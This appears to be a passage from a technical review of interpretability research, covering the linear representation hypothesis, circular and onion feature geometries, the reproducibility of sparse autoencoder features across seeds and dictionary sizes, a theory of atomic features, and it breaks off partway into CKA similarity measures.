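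A probe's control has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

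Even a probe that passes such controls can miss part of a concept, because some concepts cannot be fully represented by a single direction.

### Circles, onions and spirals

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need two or more dimensions. They first had to exclude ordinary features that together only look like one. Latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they count as two features if they vary independently. Dog breeds also need several dimensions, but they count as separate features because a text that activates one breed leaves the others off. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

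A circle passes this test. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). A probe along the first axis gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and a probe along any other single axis gives other days the same or nearly the same value. The two coordinates aren't independent either, because their squares always add up to 1.

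Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days and months each formed a circle in calendar order. GPT-2's circles for days, months and years ranked among the top 30 of 1,000 groups on an automatic score for irreducibility.

The intervention used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. The experimenters moved the activation for "Monday" to the position of another day on the circle, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average, and measured how far the answer shifted. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8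 of the weekday problems, so a model can form a circle without successfully using it for arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" lies a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the layer 2 activation round the circle in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3° along the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Steering part of the way towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while steering along a direction outside the circle changed it by an hour or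 two. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

This retest reproduces the calendar order but not the smooth ring. Gupta and colleagues describe seven discrete states, each extending outward from the centre like a spoke. This is somewhat closer to the original hypothesis, since a spoke is a direction. But seven spokes in one plane are far from perpendicular, so a reading along one always picks up its neighbours.

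A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running activation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of six sizes to memorise and repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, so that swapping the contents of one subspace would swap one symbol. These swaps worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest.

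The smallest networks store all the positions in the same dimensions at different scales. A decimal number works in a similar way. To store the digits 3, 7 and 2, one can write 3.72, where a digit's position determines its size. The second digit has no axis of its own, and reading it means first taking away the 3. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because one has to peel off the layers in order. To test it, they replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between the two symbols' embeddings, scaled to fit the position:

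| Share of edits that worked | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Each figure is the mean of five training runs. The search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks that solved a related task in another way, so the method is unlikely to be why it failed here. The result refutes the strong LRH as a claim about all neural networks. It also suggests that networks use separate subspaces when they have enough room for the task. It is unknown whether any large transformer is ever so short of room that it uses onion representations instead.

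Lee and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a third shape, a spiral along which GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B place the numbers in two-digit sums. The spiral combines a line, along which the numbers increase, with a circle that they go around. If one turn takes ten steps, 12 and 22 share a position on the circle but differ along the line.

### How far "direction" can stretch

Circles and spirals fit the hypothesis if a feature may occupy a subspace of a few dimensions rather than a single line. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and call their circles linear in one sense and non-linear in another. But every activation space is a subspace of itself, so without a limit on the number of dimensions, "features lie in linear subspaces" is true of any network.

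Engels and colleagues add enough conditions to avoid this. In their version, an activation is a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Each feature is irreducible and has its own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. Onion representations break these conditions, so the widened claim does rule something out, but it is less precise than the one-dimensional claim. "Month lies along a direction" implies that a single number captures the month, while "month lies in a plane" is equally compatible with a ring and with seven or twelve spokes. Engels and colleagues also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

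Even for a one-dimensional feature, "direction" has more than one meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, in which a feature can be a displacement added to an activation, a set of weights that reads a value from the activation, one term in a sum that makes up the activation, or a subspace. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a similar distinction between linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each weight.

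A probe can read a feature perfectly and still be the wrong vector to add when steering a model. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). A "cat" probe that is unaffected by happiness must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) meets this condition, scoring 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). If a researcher steers by adding the cat probe (1, −0.75) to the activation, the cat score rises, but the happiness score falls by about 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the cat score without changing the happiness score.

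Yao and colleagues note that rescaling the coordinates can change the angle between a probe and a steering vector. At some points inside a transformer's attention heads, such rescalings leave the model's output unchanged, so a claim about angles there cannot be a claim about the model's behaviour. The residual stream does not allow these output-preserving rescalings.

The choice between the two readings affects how many features a layer can hold. Let $m$ be the number of features, $k$ the largest number active at once, and $d$ the number of dimensions. If the network may use any method to decode the features, older results show that $d$ of the order of $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. If every feature must be readable by a linear probe to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ must be at least of the order of

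$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

and that $k^2 \log m$ suffices. The sufficient number comes from limiting interference. If each probe picks up at most $\varepsilon/k$ from any other feature, then $k$ active features disturb it by at most $\varepsilon$.

Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles $\log m$, so superposition on a huge scale is possible even with linear probes. But activating ten times as many features at once requires roughly ten times the dimensions with free decoding, and close to a hundred times with linear decoding. These theorems apply to any linear code, but they do not show whether trained networks use such codes. Because the constants are unspecified, they also do not give the number of features for a particular model.

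### A version that evidence can refute

Most papers that invoke the LRH use the weak form, and Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply, "that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Success with one feature is also no reason to expect success with the next, and new models keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

Their remedy is to name four things in every claim: the model $M$, the place $l$ in the model, the feature $f$ and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The claim must also specify whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, writing $h_l(x)$ for the activation and $y_f(x)$ for the correct label, the claim is that some linear map keeps the average error under a stated tolerance:

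$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_f\big(W h_l(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the penalty for a wrong reading. A claim of use also requires that a specified intervention on that representation change the model's output in the corresponding way. The formation claim is true of "mine, yours, empty" but false of "black, white, empty" in OthelloGPT at layer 4, on random legal games with a 5% error tolerance. GPT-2's weekday circle would need a separate entry for use, whether or not the formation claim is true of it.

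This makes the LRH testable, but it also splits it into many narrower hypotheses. "OthelloGPT encodes ownership linearly at layer 4", for example, is a claim about one model. Anything like a law would have to predict which combinations of model, location, feature and dataset will turn out linear. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that assume the LRH to justify a method, but only one under the heading of when it holds.

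### When linear relations form

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is about facts that link a subject to an object, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer produces an activation $s$ for the name. Many non-linear layers later, the model produces a final activation $o$, from which it outputs "trumpet". For some relations, one formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, approximates all the computation in between, with the same $W$ and $b$ for every musician. Hernandez and others had earlier found that this held for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations.

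Merullo and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how often the training texts mention the facts. They estimated $W$ and $b$ for each relation from eight examples, by averaging how the model's final activation responds to small changes in $s$. To score these estimates, they used them to calculate an edit to one subject's activation that should make the model give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The score, called causality, is the share of such edits that succeed.

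They then counted how often each subject and object appear in the same stretch of training text. The makers of the OLMo models publish their training data in order, so they could track these counts through eight stages of training, covering about 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, a third model, they had only total counts.

The score correlated more strongly with how often subject and object occurred together ($r = 0.82$) than with how often the subject ($0.66$) or the object ($0.59$) occurred alone. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. It made little difference when in training a relation reached this threshold. Relations that had passed it by the first stage, after 41 billion tokens, already tended to have high scores.

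This is far more precise than the weak LRH because it gives a number that results from the next relation could contradict. The rule has the same form in all three models, but the constant varies, much as stiffness varies between springs, and nobody can yet calculate it in advance. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

The main result covers only 24 factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation in OLMo 7B fell to 0.42, perhaps because counting how often two words appear together is a poor measure of how often a text expresses that kind of knowledge. The finding also concerns a linear map from one activation to another, which is a different member of the LRH family from a direction for "month" or "is true". A threshold for such maps does not imply a threshold for directions.

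The threshold works better as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that linear relations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it, so their later statement that rarer relations will not yield them is too strong. Models can also answer correctly about rare relations. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the linear map scored 44%, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples. It must use some other method that the rule does not describe.

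Merullo and colleagues reversed the rule to predict how often a term occurs in the training data from how linear its relation is. They fitted a statistical model on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J, which had different training data, and to relations left out of the fitting. Its estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for the same method using only the language model's confidence and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% against 41% for either alternative. Individual estimates could be far off. For example, the estimate for the constellation Boötes was 974,550 occurrences, when the true figure was 2,817.

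The evidence is weakest on intervention, because the rule links linearity to training data and nobody has changed the training data. The causality score involves changing only activations. Relations that people write about often may also be more regular in other ways. Comparing stages of training helps a little with this, because it follows the same relation as its count grows, but everything else about the model is developing at the same time. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw a causal conclusion because of the cost of retraining the models. The decisive experiment would train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often they mention one relation, with one text below the threshold and the other above it.

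## Sparse autoencoders: whether repeated runs find the same features

Merullo and colleagues tested their rule about training frequency only on relations that people had chosen and labelled. SAEs need no labels, but the features they find can support laws about a network only if those features reflect the network rather than the SAE. Laws can refer to temperature partly because mercury and digital thermometers give the same reading in the same room. Two SAEs trained on the same activations should likewise find the same features. Researchers have checked this by varying the SAE's seed, size, training data and sparsity rule while keeping the network fixed.

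### One activation, two exact descriptions

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn latents that don't match the network's features. Suppose a network encodes "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that a red square produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs this exactly with a value of 1 on both latents, for a total of 2. An SAE with a single latent for "red square" also reconstructs it exactly. Dictionary directions have length 1, so this latent points along (0.71, 0.71) and its value is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The smaller total has a lower penalty, so training favours the combined latent even if colour and shape are independent in the data.

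Combined latents take up more of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe all nine coloured shapes with two active at a time, while nine latents can describe them with one active at a time. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two schemes would need 20 and 100 latents. A large SAE has room for the longer list but a small one does not, so the features an SAE finds depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

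If one feature implies another, the SAE can merge them without any extra entries. The word "lion" always starts with L. Suppose "starts with L" lies along (1, 0) and "lion" adds (0, 1), so that "lion" produces (1, 1) and "lamp", which has no latent of its own, produces (1, 0). The SAE can tilt its "lion" latent so that it takes over a share $\delta$ of what the "L" latent contributes to "lion". The total code for "lion" is then

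$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, while the code for "lamp" stays at 1. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that for such pairs of features the reconstruction can be perfect at every value of $\delta$, and that the penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, provided the narrower feature sometimes occurs. At full absorption, the "L" latent is off for the word "lion". A researcher who labels it "starts with L" will find an exception that comes from the SAE and may have no counterpart in the network.

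### Different seeds

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries means first pairing up their latents. The usual measure of how well two latents match is the cosine similarity of their directions, which for directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across SAEs. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They applied it separately to the decoder directions, which the SAE adds up to rebuild an activation, and the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at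 least 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.035. But the threshold is still lenient enough to match related but different features. For example, decoder directions for "red" at (1, 0) and "red square" at (0.71, 0.71) have a similarity of 0.71, so they would narrowly count as a match.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, yet they shared just 42% of their latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that, on average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

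Repeated runs can find different features because an SAE's loss, unlike a linear probe's, has many local optima, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. Some of the latents without a match in another run had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. The SAEs in those studies were smaller and used the penalty on total code, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer design called TopK. Instead of applying a penalty, TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. In their comparison, SAEs of the older design agreed more across seeds, and larger dictionaries agreed less. They also found a likely flaw in a study that matched latents between layers of Gemma 2. The study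 used a public collection of SAEs that had all started from the same seed.

### Different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size yields canonical units, their term for a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). Earlier work had given reason to doubt this, because a small SAE had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, including one for letters and one for digits. Researchers call this feature splitting.

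Researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already contained.

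Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

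The latents missing from small SAEs are compatible with a canonical list of features, since a small SAE may have learned only part of it. The Einstein result is harder to reconcile with such a list, because it suggests that larger SAEs replace simple features with combinations. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. It also has the same bias toward sparse sums as any other SAE, so the parts it finds may not be atomic either.

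### Labels without learning

A latent that other runs miss can have a clear meaning without being something the network learned to represent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised, so the networks had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents' automatic labels and the reconstructions scored about as well as those from trained models. Random layers still receive real text and probably preserve much of its structure, including which word they have just received, so a latent can get a clear label by tracking something in the text.

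Repeatability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from randomly initialised ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. Many latents recurred across seeds in the trained network, but most did not in the random one, although automatic labels could still score highly there.

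### Stable latents and reproducible subspaces

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and recorded how often each latent recurred. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). The agreement is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions, and the dictionaries were half the size.

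They then removed some of the latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions of the next word. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still had only a small effect, while removing the stable ones had a much larger one. So the latents that matter most to GPT-2's predictions are also the most likely to recur across runs. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responds to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer".

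Although their individual directions differ, the unstable latents from one seed span nearly the same subspace as those from another. Two SAEs can, for example, learn the same plane but different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the data identified the plane but not the features within it.

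In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents have an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so knowing the region gives little information about any one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

Agreement also varies with the design of the SAE. These are some of their results for the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

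| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total code | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK that must also work at smaller $k$ | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The SAE with a penalty on total code is the most stable, but that penalty favours a single "red square" feature over separate "red" and "square" features. If every run merges the same features, the runs will agree perfectly and still misdescribe the network. Agreement between seeds is necessary but not sufficient for a canonical list of features.

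Dictionary size also complicates the comparison. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the SAE's own weights when training on Pythia 70M. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still live in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared latents rose from fewer than about 330 to around 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Steering along the surviving latents worked in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty, though this counts only latents for which a language model could produce a valid label.

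### More data

Longer training did not eliminate the disagreements in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough for a reconstruction almost as good as the reference. The latents themselves were much further from it:

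| Share of latents that strictly match the reference | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total code | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK (TopK applied to a whole batch) | 2% | 17% | 29% |

An SAE can reconstruct activations well using latents that another SAE does not share, so good reconstruction scores are not evidence that the individual latents are correct.

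The figures are hard to interpret as a measure of convergence, because two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds might not agree perfectly either. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. A shared starting point should make matches more likely, so agreement between different seeds could be even lower.

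Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same latents as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution. It also assumes that the best solution is unique up to the order of its entries, which is the point in dispute.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to derive uniqueness from the LRH. The same three researchers had earlier calculated how many linearly readable features a layer can hold. They now state the hypothesis as

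$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is present. At most $K$ of the $M$ features are active at once. The directions must satisfy $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This ensures that the activation determines the feature strengths. If two different lists of strengths gave the same activation, their difference $v$ would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries and $Av$ would be zero, which would violate the condition.

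The uniqueness theorem applies to any other dictionary of the same kind that also describes every activation exactly. Such a dictionary cannot do so with fewer than $K$ active entries. If it has fewer than $M$ entries in total, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. If it matches the original on both numbers, it contains the same entries, possibly in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the entries of the original dictionary atomic features.

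The theorem rules out the nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes, which uses one latent where the original uses two, only by assuming that the features are "rich", meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together, at strengths that vary freely. If red can have strength 3 while square has strength 1, the activation is (3, 1), which doesn't lie along the "red square" direction, so one latent is not enough. In Leask and colleagues' example, no shape is both red and blue, and every feature is either on or off, so the assumption fails and nine latents can describe every shape using one latent at a time. Ordinary text doesn't literally satisfy the assumption either, since most sets of several dozen topics never appear in the same passage.

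Peng and colleagues also measure sparsity by the number of active latents, not by the total code (the sum of the latents' activations). If "red" has strength 3 and "square" has strength 1, using a separate latent for each gives a total code of 4. Using 1.41 of a combined "red square" latent plus 2 of "red" gives the same activation with a total of 3.41. A penalty on the total code therefore still favours the combined latent here, but a TopK SAE's sparsity limit doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both use two latents.

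### Recovering the most common features first

The uniqueness theorem concerns perfect dictionaries, and a real SAE is both approximate and probably far too small. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents then recovers every feature for which

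$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Suppose the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$. The tail $T(m)$ is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the theorem guarantees features up to a rank proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Making the dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many features.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own. Separate words work better when each thing has to be described separately, and the most useful ones remain in a dictionary of any size.

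The theorem makes the disagreement between SAEs less puzzling. As the dictionary grows, the theorem guarantees the recovery of more features, but these make up a smaller share of the dictionary. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. The theorem also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' observation that unstable latents are active less often. Paulo and Belrose's evidence on frequency is more mixed, since many of their unmatched latents were active quite often.

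This result depends on several assumptions. Every text must have exactly $K$ active features, and the researcher must give the SAE the same $K$, which nobody knows for a real model. Any two features must appear separately often enough, and their strengths must be well spread. Training must reach an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees and found that recovery could tolerate some error in $K$. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and verified the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. The verification is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show whether language models meet them.

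Features such as "lion" and "starts with L" break the requirement that each feature sometimes appears without the other, because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". A third theorem covers families of one broad feature and two narrower ones. It shows that a large enough SAE recovers when each feature is active, but it does not guarantee that the SAE recovers their directions. The SAE can subtract some of the "L" direction from the "lion" direction and make up for it with a larger code for "L". This changes the geometry but not which words activate each latent.

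### Three predictions

The theorems imply that many latents of a small SAE should reappear in larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts should share features common in both sets of texts, and that large SAEs should recover broad and narrow features together. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

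In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by the texts on which they were active gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These results count against the view that latents only split into narrower ones. Like Gerasimov and colleagues' test, this test did not require the encoder directions to match.

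For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of SAEs. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Principal components are known to be sensitive to the data, so outperforming them is a weak test. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would be a better test, because it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the texts.

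The third test used letters at the start of words, places and biological species, each arranged from broad to narrow. On average, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in large ones. For the Gemini model, these are the shares of words on which the latent for "starts with a" was active:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
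|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues describe the latents of smaller SAEs as molecules, meaning mixtures of atomic features. For example, if an SAE has only one latent available for the features "pet", "dog" and "cat", it learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. To examine real mixtures, the researchers used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms, so their results show how smaller SAEs relate to a larger one but do not establish that the larger one's latents are atomic.

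The dip in the middle also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Feature splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, and less from SAE size.

This is the most lawlike proposal so far for what SAEs find. It predicts which features should recur, states its conditions, and could have failed on texts and dictionary sizes not used to derive it. It is less precise than the percentages suggest because the constant $C$ is unknown. The theory predicts that many latents persist but not how many, so 40% would have been compatible with it as well as 70%. The experiments cover only two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream of ordinary language models as a next step. Matching dictionaries also doesn't involve intervening on the network, so it cannot show that the models use the recovered features.

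### Features that are not directions

The atomic theory assumes that every feature has a single direction, but an SAE returns directions whether or not this is true. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the form of an SAE's encoder determines the shape of the regions of activation space where a latent can activate. Each latent can match one concept only if the network's concepts occupy regions of that shape. Two SAE designs can therefore find different features in the same network when they are built on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged.

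*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption that concepts are directions with one in which they are points. An SAE can stretch directions without limit, so it can reconstruct any activation inside a cone, whereas it can only mix points, which keeps its reconstructions within the region they enclose. Gerasimov and colleagues cite the paper's argument that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of directions, so runs with different seeds should be expected to find different sets.

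Curved features could also stop the list of recovered features from growing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as dividing its latents among features. If every feature is either on or off, the SAE does best by giving each feature one latent, starting with the most common, much as the recovery principle predicts. But a circular feature can take up many more latents. In a small experiment, they trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that dozens of latents, each covering a short arc, kept lowering the loss.

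If adding latents to a common circular feature keeps improving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for long enough, another latent there will help more than one for a rare new feature. In one simulation with a single curved feature among many simple ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The result depends heavily on the curved feature's exact shape. When the simulated points also varied in their distance from the centre, a few latents were enough to represent it and the problem disappeared. The weekday "spokes" that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B vary in this way, which is mildly reassuring if they are typical.

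Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes need not contradict their theory, because ordinary features that tend to be active together can form a curve. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs waste latents on curved features, because nobody knows how often a network's features occur or what shapes they have.

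## Similarity of whole representations across models

Two SAEs can describe the same network with different latents, and matching latents between two networks is even harder. Many researchers instead compare whole representations by checking which inputs have similar representations in each network. This method needs no labels or dictionaries, and it tests a broad form of universality, the claim that good networks arrange the same inputs in much the same way.

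### Two measures

Suppose one network's activations have 768 entries and another's have 4,096. A direction in the first space has no counterpart in the second, but a researcher can run both networks on the same 1,000 inputs and make a 1,000-by-1,000 table for each. Each cell holds the inner product of the network's activations on two inputs (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries), which is large when the activations are long and point the same way. The two tables are the same size regardless of how many dimensions each network has.

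Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others introduced in 2019, measures how well the tables match. The researcher first subtracts each network's average activation, then computes the tables $K$ and $L$, and finally

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a representation or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged.

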